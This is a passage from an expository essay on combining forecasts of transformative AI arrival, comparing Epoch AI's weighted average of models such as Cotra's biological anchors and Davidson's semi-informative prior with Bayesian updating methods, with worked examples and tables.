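Here *P*(TAI) is the probability that transformative AI arrives by some year, *A*₁ is the claim that the first model's assumptions are true, and *P*(TAI | *A*₁) is the probability the first model gives. The formula is the law of total probability, which applies when exactly one of several hypotheses is true. It multiplies the event's probability under each hypothesis by the chance that the hypothesis is true, then adds the results. Someone who considered only Cotra's and Davidson's models, and was 60% confident in Cotra's, would put the chance of TAI by 2050 at 0.6 × 47% + 0.4 × 11%, or about 33%.

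In this formula, the models are rival hypotheses and each weight is a credence, or degree of belief, in one of them. A weight of 0.6 on Cotra's model means a 60% chance that her assumptions are right.

Averaging the two probability distributions keeps both Cotra's large chance of arrival by mid-century and Davidson's large chance of a very long wait, whereas a compromise between their dates would land in a period that neither model singles out. Averaging is also easier than updating, because the forecaster only has to judge how far to trust each model and doesn't have to find likelihoods.

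### Five models and eight sets of weights

Epoch AI asked eight staff members how likely it was that each of five models was essentially accurate in its assumptions and method. It rescaled each person's answers to add up to one and averaged them across the group. Three of the models were outside views: Davidson's prior, a count of past insights and a projection from past growth modes. The other two were Cotra's model and a model of whole brain emulation, which means scanning a human brain and running a copy of it as software. The emulation model separately estimates when there will be enough computation, enough funding, good enough scanners and enough neuroscience, and uses the latest of the four dates.

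| Model | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Mean weight | Range of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors (Cotra) | 8% | 47% | 78% | 0.50 | 0.14–0.83 |
| Semi-informative prior (Davidson) | 6% | 11% | 20% | 0.28 | 0.08–0.50 |
| Growth modes | 3% | 8% | 21% | 0.16 | 0.04–0.29 |
| Insights | 4% | 8% | 15% | 0.03 | 0–0.15 |
| Whole brain emulation | 1% | 25% | 88% | 0.03 | 0–0.07 |
| Epoch AI's weighted average | 8% | 27% | 54% | | |

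All eight gave Cotra's and Davidson's models more than half the weight between them, and differed mainly over how to divide it. The three outside views together got 47% of the mean weight, so the average is close to an even split between the two kinds of forecast. Brain emulation scored low because recent progress in AI had little to do with copying brains, and because the model relied on projections of computing power that had not come true. (The eight published sets of weights actually average 0.52 for Cotra's model and 0.14 for growth modes. Using those figures would raise the 2050 result by less than a percentage point.)

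The average has a median of 2089 and reaches 90% only in 3022. Its values differ slightly from what a reader gets by multiplying the table's probabilities by the mean weights, which is about 6% by 2030, 29% by 2050 and 51% by 2100. This is probably because Epoch AI fitted a gamma distribution, a smooth curve often used for waiting times, to the known points of each model and then averaged the curves instead of the points. A gamma curve has two adjustable numbers and generally can't pass through three points. The simplest kind has a constant yearly chance of arrival. Starting in 2022 with a chance of 2% a year, it gives 15% by 2030, 43% by 2050 and 79% by 2100, compared with Cotra's 8%, 47% and 78%. This curve is too high in 2030 and 2100 and too low in 2050, and the published average differs from the direct calculation in the same directions.

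The fitting matters much more in the far tail. Even after Cotra's model and brain emulation have both reached 100%, the average cannot reach 90% until the three outside views have reached about 79%, and their curves climb for many centuries. Every gamma curve also eventually reaches 100%, so the fit excludes Davidson's 10% chance that AGI is impossible and any other chance that it never arrives. Epoch AI warned that the extrapolation had an important subjective component. The year 3022 comes mostly from that extrapolation and is little evidence of when anyone expects AGI.

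### The case for using many models

Luke Muehlhauser, then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defended combining forecasts in a 2013 essay, *Model Combination and Adjustment*. He argued that an outside view works best when the past cases have a causal structure similar to the new one, and an inside view works best when forecasters understand that structure well. For events that meet neither condition, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, recommended picturing the causal process and drawing only loose, qualitative conclusions from it. Hanson instead preferred categories that had already proved useful on familiar problems, because he thought it was far too easy to invent new theories about unfamiliar ones.

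Yudkowsky complained that when people used outside views in such cases, everyone seemed to choose a different reference class and get a different answer, and that the answers were more precise than anyone's knowledge could justify. His example was the claim that the economy's next growth mode will have a doubling time of between a month and a year. Muehlhauser thought these problems came from relying on one reference class. He proposed using many and weighting them by relevance, as people do when they choose a restaurant in an unfamiliar city from online reviews, a friend's advice and their own usual tastes. He also recommended saying "an outside view" instead of "the outside view", because "the" hides the fact that somebody picked the class.

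This argument supports some parts of Epoch AI's average better than others. It is a good reason to average Davidson's prior with the insight and growth-mode models, since each depends on a debatable choice of past cases. But Muehlhauser used the inside view separately, to adjust the combined estimate at the end. In his example, a diner who has already chosen a restaurant eats a fruit that makes sour food taste sweet for an hour. The diner then expects to enjoy the meal less, and adjusts the estimate directly instead of averaging this knowledge with the reviews. Cotra's model might be one of the forecasts to average or a reason to adjust their average, and *Model Combination and Adjustment* does not explain how to decide which.

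Muehlhauser also offered an apparent success for the inside view. The speed of single processors had risen for decades, and an outside view would have extended the trend, but someone who understood power consumption and heat could expect it to fail around 2005, and it failed in 2004. A researcher he asked to check whether anyone had predicted this found that industry reports had identified the main physical obstacles well in advance and dated them quite accurately. But nobody seems to have predicted that speeds would stall, and the reports' speed projections stayed far too high until 2007. Engineers understood what limits processor speed far better than anyone understands what AGI requires, which is a reason not to give a compute model nearly all the weight just because it describes a mechanism.

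### A personal forecast built from averages

An average of forecasts can include one like Ben Snodin's, which he spent about forty hours building as a self-described non-expert. His inside view gave a 57% chance that AGI would not change the world as much as the industrial revolution did, and he treated this as transformative AI never arriving. Within the other 43%, he gave a 30% chance that neural networks would basically be enough, and dated that case with a more cautious version of Cotra's model. He used gut feeling for the remaining 70%.

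His "outside view" was itself an average. Half of it was Davidson's prior, in two versions, and 20% was Cotra's model with her own numbers. The other 30% came from a 2016 survey of AI researchers, two forecasters who expected AGI soon and one who expected it late. To adjust for bias, he then moved the inside view three years later and half of the outside view seven years later. His final forecast gave the outside view 80% of the weight and the inside view 20%. It put the chance of transformative AI at 5% by 2030, 21% by 2050 and 37% by 2100.

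Multiplying the weights through gives Davidson's prior 40% of the final forecast, other people's opinions 24%, and Cotra's model about 19%, most of which was counted as part of the outside view. So "80% outside view" greatly overstates how much of the forecast rests on base rates and past cases. Snodin thought the division between inside and outside views was pretty arbitrary and that the result was especially sensitive to it. A reader objected to the 10% shares for "short timelines people" and "long timelines people" because forecasters were being chosen by their conclusions, not the quality of their reasoning.

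Opinions also fit poorly into the formula. A model has assumptions that might be true or false, but a person's overall opinion may draw on several models, so a weight on it can only express trust in that person. For this reason, Epoch AI left five judgment-based forecasts out of its average of models and combined them with a different formula, the geometric mean of odds. This gave a median of 2045, 44 years earlier than the median for the models. Epoch AI's review did not combine the two results, and nobody answered a reader who asked how much weight each group should get.

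### Can only one model be right?

The law of total probability applies only if exactly one of the hypotheses is true. Muehlhauser seems to have had this condition in mind when he said, in *Model Combination and Adjustment*, that he deliberately wrote "model combination" instead of "model averaging". He linked the remark to a machine-learning paper, *Turning Bayesian Model Averaging Into Bayesian Model Combination*, in which Monteith, Carroll and colleagues tried to explain why Bayesian model averaging, though optimal in theory, often performs worse than cruder methods in practice. Bayesian model averaging uses the same weighted sum as Epoch AI, but calculates each model's weight from data, as the probability that that model generated the data. They concluded that the method allows for uncertainty about which model is correct but still assumes that only one is.

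Minka (2002), in *Bayesian model averaging is not model combination*, gives an example in which three circles overlap and a point belongs to a class if it lies inside at least two of them. Each of three models uses a different circle and predicts that every point inside it is a member. All three models are wrong, but a majority vote among them is always right. Bayesian averaging instead moves its weight toward whichever circle fits the data slightly better, so its accuracy gets worse as data accumulate. Minka calls the method "soft model selection" because it spreads weight across the models only while there are too few data to identify the best one.

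Monteith and colleagues used ten decision trees, a simple type of classifier, to test the idea on 50 data sets. Bayesian averaging classified 81.6% of cases correctly, slightly worse than a single tree at 82.4%. When they instead assigned probabilities to different ways of mixing the trees, accuracy rose to 83.9%.

Statisticians distinguish cases where the true model is on the list from cases where it is not. According to *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (2017), Bayesian averaging is the right solution when the true model is listed and the prior is correct, but otherwise, with enough data, it selects the single model closest to the truth. *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings* (2026) agrees and recommends choosing weights by how well the combination predicts data held back for testing. Forecasters of AGI have no such data. Epoch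 AI's weights came from judgment, and they can't shift entirely to one model as long as they stay fixed. Averaging AGI forecasts therefore avoids the practical failure that Minka described, but we still need to know what the weights mean if several models are right or none is.

Cotra's and Davidson's models could easily both be right, because Davidson deliberately left most of what is known about how AI works out of his prior. Suppose it rains on 30% of June days in some town, but the chance of rain tomorrow is 80% given that the barometer is falling. Both figures can be correct, because the second uses more information. It would therefore be odd to ask for the probability that the 30% is true and the 80% false. A forecaster who trusted both the records and the barometer would have no reason to average the two figures and say 55%.

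There is a way to make sense of averaging the two. The barometer might be broken, and if it is, the forecaster should go back to 30%. The weight on the base rate is then the chance that the barometer is useless. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give the general formula,

*P*(*X*) = *P*(*X* | *A*) *P*(*A*) + *P*(*X* | not *A*) *P*(not *A*)

where *X* is the event and *A* is the claim that the argument about it is sound. They were writing about calculations that a catastrophe is extremely unlikely. If a report puts the risk at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if so, the real risk is about one in a million.

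For AGI, *A* is the claim that the compute model is sound, and Davidson's prior covers the case in which it isn't. The two cases exclude each other and cover every possibility, so the objection about exclusivity no longer applies, and the arithmetic is otherwise unchanged.

The average for 2050 is still 33% if the compute model has a 60% chance of being sound. But the right fallback depends on why the model fails. A shortage of training data would delay AGI beyond Cotra's dates and perhaps beyond Davidson's, while a shortcut through several specialized systems would make it arrive earlier. Davidson's prior is the right fallback only if these possibilities roughly cancel out.

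Rescaling the staff's answers hides the possibility that none of the models is right. Suppose somebody gives Cotra's model a 40% chance of being accurate and Davidson's 20%, which leaves 40% for neither. Rescaling turns the first two figures into 67% and 33%, for a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2050. If the 40% for neither is kept, the result also depends on how likely transformative AI by 2050 is if both models are wrong. The overall chance is 25% if that likelihood is 10%, and 49% if it is 70%. Ord and colleagues could tell that their correction would raise the estimate, because almost any alternative to one in a billion is higher. For a forecast in the middle of the range, the correction could raise or lower it.

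Averaging is also a problem when two models describe different routes to the same event. Daniel Eth questioned the use of a linear average for brain emulation in reply to *Literature review of TAI timelines* (Sevilla, 2023), the forum post announcing Epoch AI's review. Transformative AI arrives when the first route succeeds, so a second route should raise the probability. If emulation has a 25% chance by 2050, and machine learning independently has a 47% chance, the chance of at least one is 60%, whereas their equal-weighted average is 36%. Sevilla replied that many of the other models, including the outside views, already allow for emulation implicitly. That is a fair answer for Davidson's prior, which covers AGI by any method, but a weaker one for Cotra's model, which estimates the cost of training a neural network. Brain emulation had only 3% of the weight, so the effect on this average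 is small.

### How much the choices matter

Epoch AI advised readers to take its combined dates "with a large pinch of salt" because they are sensitive to the weights and the method. The eight respondents who gave weights were colleagues at one organization and had read the same models, but their weights still differed enough to change the results substantially. Applied to the probabilities in the table, the weights of the respondent who most favored Cotra's model give about 41% by 2050 and 69% by 2100, while those of the respondent who least favored it give 16% and 33%. For 2030 the two sets of weights give similar results, 7% and 5%, because Cotra's and Davidson's models happened to give similar figures for that year.

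The review also cautioned against reading the weights as exact credences, describing them as a rough guide to how much the team trusted each model relative to the others. This caution is sensible, but it weakens the argument for the formula, which is a law of probability only when the weights are credences. If the weights are instead ratings of trustworthiness, the weighted sum is a reasonable summary of the team's views, but another summary might be just as reasonable.

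In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) suggest that decision-makers may do better not to average forecasts as if they were independent data points. They recommend comparing the ideas about technological change behind the forecasts, such as whether larger versions of current systems will be enough, and testing plans against each idea. Epoch AI's average of 27% for 2050 illustrates their concern. Cotra's model gives 47% and the three outside views give between 8% and 11%, so most of the weight lies on models that put the probability far from 27%. A government that prepares only for the average could be poorly prepared whichever of these models is closer to the truth. Still, a funder deciding how much to spend on a risk that matters only if AGI arrives by 2050 needs a single probability, which comparing scenarios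 does not supply.

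## Using the prior as a starting point that the compute model updates

Davidson meant his prior as an incomplete answer, but averaging it with Cotra's model treats both as complete answers to the same question. In his report for Coefficient Giving, he imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956 and each year learned only the inputs to AI research and that nobody had built AGI yet. His distribution is what that person could reasonably believe in 2021. Everyone else knows more, and he expected readers to start from his figures and revise them.

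A forecaster who starts from the prior and updates it with the compute model can accept both. The prior covers what the history of research suggests about a project like AGI, and the compute model adds evidence about this particular project. The forecaster doesn't have to guess the chance that one is true and the other false, which was the awkward part of averaging. They can also revise the prior more when the new evidence is stronger, whereas a fixed weight stays the same regardless of the evidence.

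### What the prior leaves out

The isolated person may know that a serious scientific field has been trying to build AGI since 1956, that such fields have a good record, and that AGI would probably have a massive impact on society. They may also use past and projected trends in the number of researchers and the amount of computation, along with some intuitions about what a sensible distribution looks like. For instance, Davidson thought it would be unreasonable for someone with only this evidence to consider AGI ten times as likely to arrive in the 2050s as in the 2060s.

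He excluded all evidence about how AI works and what it has achieved. This rules out comparing AI's abilities with a person's or its design with the brain's, and estimating how much of the work is done or how much computation AGI needs. It even rules out the modest claim that AGI would not arrive before 2023 because the systems of the time were too far from it. The isolated person may know that most experts think AGI is feasible in principle, but not when they expect it to arrive.

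Davidson made some exceptions to his rules about what the isolated person knows. Nobody in 1956 could have known that AI would become a serious field and still be aiming at AGI decades later, but he imagined telling the person this. He also imagined telling them the efficiency gain on ImageNet, which he used to set the exchange rate between researchers and computation. He conceded that his rules did not strictly allow this. The biological estimates in some of his computation-based trials are a bigger exception, because they are estimates of the computation AGI needs. A strict update would have to avoid counting that evidence twice.

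### Directions without distances

Davidson also described how four kinds of evidence might change a reader's forecast. The AI of 2021 could not run a company or conduct scientific research, which should lower the probability of AGI in the next few years. The size of the reduction depends on how far the reader thinks that AI was from AGI, how fast and steadily the gap is closing, and how confident the reader is in these judgments. Surveys of experts gave higher probabilities for the coming decades than Davidson did, so readers who trust those surveys should raise their own. The steady growth of income per person is a reason to doubt that AGI will soon speed growth up, but several models fitted to the much longer record of world output predict an acceleration this century.

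The fourth kind is Cotra's forecast. Davidson advised readers who find it convincing to "update your probabilities towards those offered by the report". He described her probabilities for the coming decades as slightly higher than his. That is fair for 2030, when hers is 8% and his is 6%, but by 2050 hers is more than four times his, so how far the reader moves matters a great deal. He gave no formula for the size of the update, though he said of the surveys that more trust should mean a larger one. That is consistent with Bayes' rule, but also with a weighted average, in which a reader who half trusts Cotra could move halfway to her probabilities.

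The one revision he calculated, for readers sure that AGI would not arrive by 2025, uses much simpler evidence, for which the likelihoods are obvious. If AGI were going to arrive in 2023, the chance of reaching the end of 2025 without it would be zero, and if it were going to arrive in 2030, the chance would be one. Cotra's forecast doesn't rule out whole years like this.

It is better for a reader to leave the prior as it is and multiply it by a separate likelihood than to choose a first-trial probability that agrees with her findings. Davidson gave an example of how the second approach goes wrong. Suppose AGI certainly needs more than 10²⁰ FLOP, and there is a 90% chance that 10⁴⁰ FLOP is enough. If each tenfold increase counts as a trial and there is one virtual success, the prior that fits these two facts gives AGI a better than even chance by 10²³ FLOP. These distributions have long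 tails, so leaving only 10% beyond 10⁴⁰ FLOP requires putting most of the probability close to the start. Raising the 90% to 95% lowers the halfway point to about 10²¹ FLOP, although the reader has learned only that the upper limit is more secure.

### Pulling a forecast toward the average

Kahneman and Tversky did give a formula for how far to move, though for a forecaster who starts from an impression of the case and has to move toward the reference class. They had found that people match their predictions to their impressions. An editor who says that only one novel in twenty has impressed her more will predict sales in the top 5%, even if she admits that sales are very hard to predict. The best prediction lies somewhere between that figure and the average for novels of the same type:

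corrected estimate = class average + ρ × (intuitive estimate − class average)

Here ρ is the correlation between past predictions and outcomes. It is 0 if the editor's impressions are worthless and 1 if they are perfect. Suppose she expects a novel to sell 12,000 copies, and similar novels sell 4,000 on average. If she correctly picks the better seller of two manuscripts 80% of the time, ρ is roughly 2 × 0.8 − 1, or 0.6. The corrected estimate is then 8,800 copies.

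Under their rule for the remaining uncertainty, the range for a single book should be √(1 − ρ²) times as wide as the range for the whole class. With a ρ of 0.4, it is still 92% as wide. Many of their students found this hard to believe, because a correlation of 0.4 sounds like it should narrow the range more.

One objection is that a forecaster who follows the formula will almost never predict an exceptional outcome. Kahneman and Tversky replied that a fallible forecaster can correctly predict a few exceptional outcomes only by wrongly predicting many others. This applies to a one-off event like AGI too, since nobody knows in advance whether it is one of the exceptions. Kahneman and Tversky also warned that nobody had systematically evaluated their procedures, which they offered as suggestions for better practice.

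The formula is hard to apply to AGI because there are no past predictions from which to calculate ρ and because Davidson's prior has no finite average wait. With one virtual success, doubling a long wait roughly halves the chance of waiting that long, so each further doubling adds about the same amount to the average, which grows without limit. The usual remedy is to work with the logarithm of the wait, so that going from 10 years to 100 counts the same as going from 100 to 1,000. The average is then finite, provided that AGI is possible. But the choice of scale affects the answer. If the typical wait for the class is 100 years, a model gives 25 and ρ is 0.6, the corrected estimate is 55 years on the ordinary scale and about 44 on the logarithmic one.

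### Why a distribution over dates is not a likelihood

Bayes' rule for this problem is

*P*(*t* | output) ∝ *P*(*t*) × *P*(output | *t*)

where *t* is the year AGI arrives and "output" is the compute model's result. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The second factor on the right is the likelihood, and Cotra's curve doesn't contain it for any year. Her 47% is the probability that transformative AI arrives by 2050, not the probability of getting a curve like hers if AGI arrives in 2045.

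The right way to combine a prior with a compute model's forecast depends on what the modeler believed before seeing the evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the prior gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving within thirty years and the model gives it 60%. Multiplying the two distributions gives 0.2 × 0.6 for arrival within thirty years and 0.8 × 0.4 for later, which is a 27% chance of arrival within thirty years after rescaling. This is correct only if the modeler started from even odds, so that the whole of the 60% comes from the new evidence. If the modeler instead started from the same 20%, the evidence multiplied the odds by six, from 1 to 4 up to 3 to 2, and the right answer is 60% because the model's output is already the posterior.

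In some fields the model does supply a likelihood. *Predictivistic Bayesian Forecasting System* (Kocięcki, Kolasa and Rubaszek, 2011) combined professional forecasts of US inflation with a simple statistical model that relates each value of inflation to earlier ones. The professionals' distribution was the prior, and the statistical model gave the likelihood, which is the probability of the inflation already on record given each possible future value. The method works without a record of the experts' past errors, as any method for AGI would have to. The combined forecasts had worse central estimates than the professionals' own but clearly better ranges.

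Unlike inflation, the arrival of AGI has no history of measured values. Forecasters can't use Cotra's model to calculate how probable the chip prices of 2020 were if AGI arrives in 2080. They therefore have to estimate the likelihood by judging how compute models go wrong, and different judgments lead to very different updates.

### If the model is a noisy measurement

One option is to treat the compute model like an imprecise instrument. Let *x* be the logarithm (base 10) of the number of years until AGI. The prior for *x* is a normal distribution, or bell curve, with center μ₀ and variance σ₀². The model's central estimate *m* equals the true *x* plus a normally distributed error with variance σ². Multiplying prior by likelihood gives

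exp(−(*x* − μ₀)²/2σ₀²) × exp(−(*m* − *x*)²/2σ²)

Collecting the terms in *x* turns this into a single bell curve with

mean = (μ₀/σ₀² + *m*/σ²) / (1/σ₀² + 1/σ²)

variance = 1 / (1/σ₀² + 1/σ²)

On a log10 scale, the posterior mean is therefore an average of the two estimates, each weighted by the inverse of its variance. Suppose the prior is centered on 100 years with a standard deviation of 0.6 on that scale, which puts about two-thirds of its probability between 25 and 400 years. The model gives 32 years with a standard deviation of 0.3, half the prior's, so it gets four times the weight. The posterior is centered on 40 years, with about two-thirds of its probability between 21 and 74.

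This formula gives the same result whichever forecast we call the prior. It also agrees with Kahneman and Tversky's rule for ranges, since the posterior's standard deviation is √(1 − ρ²) times the prior's if ρ is the correlation between measurements and true values. But it pulls estimates more strongly toward the prior than their method does, because it multiplies a measurement's distance from the prior's center by ρ² instead of ρ. The factors differ because raw measurements include error and so vary more than the true values, while the editor had already shrunk her estimate partway by matching it to the range of actual sales.

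The result depends heavily on σ, which has to cover every way the model could be wrong, including those the modeler left out. Kahneman and Tversky reported that when people give ranges they are 98% sure of, the truth typically falls outside more than a quarter of the time. If errors are normal, the real standard deviation is about twice the stated one. Doubling σ in the example gives the two forecasts equal weight and moves the center from 40 years to 56. Those studies tested people's intuitive ranges, and a model with explicit calculations might do better. But the exception they noted was weather forecasters, who find out the next day whether they were right, and AGI forecasters don't get such quick feedback.

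The formula's worst feature is that the posterior is always narrower than either forecast, however much the two disagree. If the prior were centered on 10,000 years and nothing else changed, the posterior would be centered on 100 years, with two-thirds of its probability between 54 and 185. But the model gives only about a 5% chance of a wait longer than 100 years, and the prior gives less than a 0.1% chance of a shorter one. Most people would conclude that one of the forecasts was badly wrong, but the formula almost rules that out because it assumes normally distributed errors.

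The possibility that AGI never arrives also needs separate treatment. An infinite wait has an infinite logarithm, so any finite measurement would reduce the probability of "never" to zero. That would be a mistake, because a compute model would produce dates even if AGI were impossible.

### If the model is either right or useless

The opposite assumption is that the model either works or provides no information. Suppose it outputs a single period *m*, such as the 2040s. With probability *q*, the model works and AGI arrives in *m*. Otherwise, the output is noise, unrelated to when AGI arrives.

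A working model gives the answer *m* only if *m* is the truth, and the prior probability of that is *p*(*m*). A broken one gives the answer *m* with some probability *g*(*m*). The two ways of getting this answer therefore have probabilities *q* × *p*(*m*) and (1 − *q*) × *g*(*m*), and the chance that the model works, now that we have seen its answer, is

*w* = *q* × *p*(*m*) / (*q* × *p*(*m*) + (1 − *q*) × *g*(*m*))

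Suppose *q* is 0.5, the prior gives the period a 5% chance, and a broken model would predict that period 25% of the time. The two routes have probabilities of 0.025 and 0.125, so the probability that the model works falls from 0.5 to *w* = 0.17. The probability that AGI arrives in the period rises from 5% to 21%. Averaging the two forecasts equally would give 53%.

The next table shows how *w* varies when the prior gives the model's answer a 5% chance.

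| Chance that a broken model gives this answer | *w* if *q* = 0.5 | *w* if *q* = 0.8 | *w* if *q* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| 5% | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 25% | 0.17 | 0.44 | 0.64 |

In the middle row, *p* and *g* are equal, so the model's answer is no evidence about whether the model works, and *w* equals *q*. If this is true of every possible answer, the posterior is a weighted average, *q* times the model's forecast plus 1 − *q* times the prior. Averaging is therefore the special case of Bayes' rule in which a broken model is as likely to produce each answer as that answer is to be true under the prior. Somebody who thinks broken models produce early dates more often than the prior implies should give a model less weight than *q* if it forecasts an early date, and more than *q* if it forecasts a late one.

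A low prior probability is not enough to make an answer suspicious. When a newspaper prints the winning number in a lottery, readers are right to believe it, even though that number had perhaps a one in a million chance of winning. A misprint would be no more likely to produce that number than any other, so *p* and *g* are equally tiny and *w* stays at *q*.

The dispute over AGI is therefore partly about which dates a broken compute model would produce. A requirement a billion times larger delays Cotra's date by only thirty-odd years, so even a badly wrong estimate of the requirement will usually lead to a date in this century. This favors the skeptic, because such a date is then weak evidence that the estimate is right. Modelers may also adjust their inputs until the final curve looks reasonable, in which case *g* will follow their own expectations. But the model could break in other ways,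 for instance if spending stops growing or computation is not the bottleneck, and it is much harder to say which dates those errors would favor.

Unlike the noisy-measurement approach, this way of updating depends on which forecast serves as the prior, because the prior is what remains if the model turns out to be broken. The all-or-nothing assumption is also too crude for real models, which can be wrong by ten years as well as by a thousand.

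### A framework that contains both

Statisticians have worked out a general method, Bayesian predictive synthesis, that includes both kinds of update. McAlinn and West (2016), in *Dynamic Bayesian Predictive Synthesis in Time Series Forecasting*, present it as a coherent basis for combining forecasts from models, individuals or other sources. Johnson and West (2018), in *Bayesian Predictive Synthesis*, begin with the likelihood problem. In theory, a decision maker could assign a probability to every possible set of forecast curves for every possible outcome and then apply Bayes' rule. In practice nobody can do this. They rely instead on a result that West and a colleague, Crosse, had published in 1992. Under certain consistency conditions, the posterior for a single model has a much simpler form:

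posterior(*y*) = ∫ α(*y* | *x*) *h*(*x*) d*x*

Here *y* is the true outcome and *h* is the distribution the model produced. The function α(*y* | *x*) is what the decision maker would believe about *y* if the model had given the single value *x* with certainty. So the forecaster draws a date from the compute model's distribution, asks what to believe if the model had given that date with certainty, and averages the answers over many draws.

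If the forecaster treats the model as a noisy measurement, each date drawn from the model gives a normal distribution centered between that date and the prior's center. Johnson and West point out that normal distributions also make it easy to correct for a model that is biased or overconfident. If the forecaster treats the model as either right or useless, they keep the drawn date with probability *w* and otherwise draw a new one from the prior.

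Because *w* depends on the date, parts of the same curve can get different weights. Suppose the model gives 60% to an early period and 40% to a later one, while the prior gives them 5% and 25%. Suppose also that a broken model would output each period 25% of the time, and that *q* is 0.5. Then *w* is 0.17 for the early period and 0.5 for the later one, and the posterior gives them 13.5% and 37.5%. An equal average of the model and the prior gives 32.5% to both.

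If the weight is the same for every date, the formula reduces to the ordinary average. Averaging is therefore a correct Bayesian update for somebody with particular beliefs about the model, and anyone who averages should be willing to defend those beliefs.

The framework's only firm requirement is that α, averaged over the outputs the forecaster expected the model to produce, must equal their prior. So a curve identical to the one they expected should leave their probabilities unchanged. To update on Cotra's forecast, a reader would need to know what they would have expected a compute model to show before they saw hers. That is hard to reconstruct honestly when people have discussed the forecast for years.

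Beyond that, the decision maker chooses α. In one of Johnson and West's examples, the decision maker distrusts surprising forecasts. A fairly precise forecast one standard deviation from the expected value gets about 30% of the weight, and one two standard deviations away gets about 8%. In another example, the decision maker discounts forecasts close to the expected value because they add little to what the decision maker already knows. Johnson and West say neither form is the correct one. Two people with the same prior and the same compute model could therefore both follow the rules and disagree about whether a surprising date deserves less weight or more.

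The more elaborate method also doesn't necessarily forecast better. Johnson and West tried a version of it on daily forecasts of the euro's price in dollars over the last 100 trading days of 2016. The typical error was almost the same as for an equal average of the models, and about 1% larger than for Bayesian model averaging. The test covered only one currency over a few months, but it gave them a new result every day that they could use to learn about the models' biases. AGI forecasters will have to choose α without any such results.

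### When the prior does no work

Another objection to starting from a prior is that good evidence makes it irrelevant. Davidson, who raised it himself, gave three examples. If Apple had already announced the release date of the next iPhone, it would be pointless to work out a semi-informative prior for it. The number of transistors on a chip has grown so steadily that forecasters can predict when it will pass some threshold by extending the trend. A large civilization on Mars would give clear warning signs long in advance, so their absence rules one out for the near future, whatever the base rates are. Davidson thought that with evidence like this, it may be more practical to form an overall view straight away.

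In the iPhone example, both kinds of update give the prior almost no weight. In the noisy-measurement version, cutting the model's standard deviation from 0.3 to 0.05 reduces the prior's weight from 20% to less than 1%. In the right-or-useless version, if the announcement has a 1% chance of being false, the announced date gets 99% of the weight, because the chance that a false announcement would name that day is no higher than the prior probability of that day. Updating reduces the prior's weight automatically when the evidence is strong, whereas a forecaster who averages would have to notice that the usual weights no longer made sense and change them by hand.

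So the objection works against the prior for AGI only if a compute model is nearly as reliable as an announcement. Half of Cotra's model resembles Davidson's transistor example. The price of computation has a long record, and extending it is a reasonable way to estimate when somebody could afford a given number of FLOP, although she expected the trend to level off eventually. The other half is the claim that a given number of FLOP would be enough for transformative AI. Her estimates of that number span more than twenty orders of magnitude, and in 2020 there was no trend to extend or completed case to check them against. Davidson advised readers to rely less on his prior the more confident they were in such arguments. Given the evidence in 2020, they could be fairly confident about when the computation would become affordable, but much less confident that it would be enough.

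## What each method does to near-term probability and to the long tail

Averaging and updating can produce quite different results from the same two forecasts. The example below illustrates this by combining Davidson's prior with Cotra's model, and its results are not anyone's published forecast. It treats AGI and transformative AI as the same event, counts time from 2023 and ignores everything since then.

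Let *x* be the base-10 logarithm of the number of years until AGI, so *x* is 1 for 10 years and 2 for 100 years. A normal distribution over *x* can approximate each forecast. For the prior, the distribution has a mean of 2.6 and a standard deviation of 0.9, which centers it on about 400 years and puts two-thirds of its probability between 50 and 3,200 years. For Cotra's model, it has a mean of 1.46 and a standard deviation of 0.44, which centers it on 29 years and puts two-thirds of its probability between 10 and 79 years. The table compares these curves with the figures that Epoch AI lists for the two forecasts.

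| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Year it reaches 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's prior, published | 6% | 11% | 20% | 2044 |
| Davidson's prior, fitted | 2.6% | 10% | 21% | 2051 |
| Cotra's model, published | 8% | 47% | 78% | 2031 |
| Cotra's model, fitted | 8.1% | 47% | 83% | 2031 |

The curve fitted to Cotra's model matches it well until mid-century, then gives probabilities that are somewhat too high. The curve fitted to the prior matches well for 2050 and 2100 but gives less than half the published probability for 2030. A wider curve, with a mean of 3.1 and a standard deviation of 1.45, matches the published figures better, giving 6%, 12% and 20% for 2030, 2050 and 2100. But its median wait is about 1,260 years, while the narrower curve's is 400, much closer to the 363 years that Davidson's formula gives in his central case with calendar-year trials. The example therefore uses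 the narrower curve, and a later test uses the wider one.

The average gives each forecast half the weight. The update treats Cotra's model as a noisy measurement whose error is as large as its stated spread. Precision weighting then gives the model's center 81% of the weight and the prior's center 19%.

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | After 2300 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 2.6% | 10% | 21% | 57% | 2421 |
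| Compute model | 8.1% | 47% | 83% | 1% | 2052 |
| Equal average | 5.3% | 29% | 52% | 29% | 2091 |
| Update | 1.7% | 26% | 70% | 3% | 2071 |

The two methods give nearly the same probability for 2050, but compared with the average, the update assigns a third as much probability to AGI by 2030 and about a tenth as much to AGI after 2300.

Part of this gap arises because the average has a later median than the update. Putting 64% of the weight on the compute model removes that difference, giving both methods a median of 2071. (Epoch AI's mean weights imply the same 64% if we count only these two models.) The average then gives 6% by 2030, 61% by 2100 and 21% after 2300, while the update gives 1.7%, 70% and 3%. The methods therefore produce very different forecasts even when they have the same median.

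### Why an average stays between its members

For any date, a weighted average of two probabilities lies between them, so no choice of weights can take the 2030 figure below 2.6% or above 8.1%. The same is true of the probability that AGI has still not arrived. *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025) gives the formula for waiting times, in which the combined probability of waiting longer than a given time is the weighted sum of the individual forecasts' probabilities. The combined probability is therefore at least the prior's weight times the prior's probability of waiting that long.

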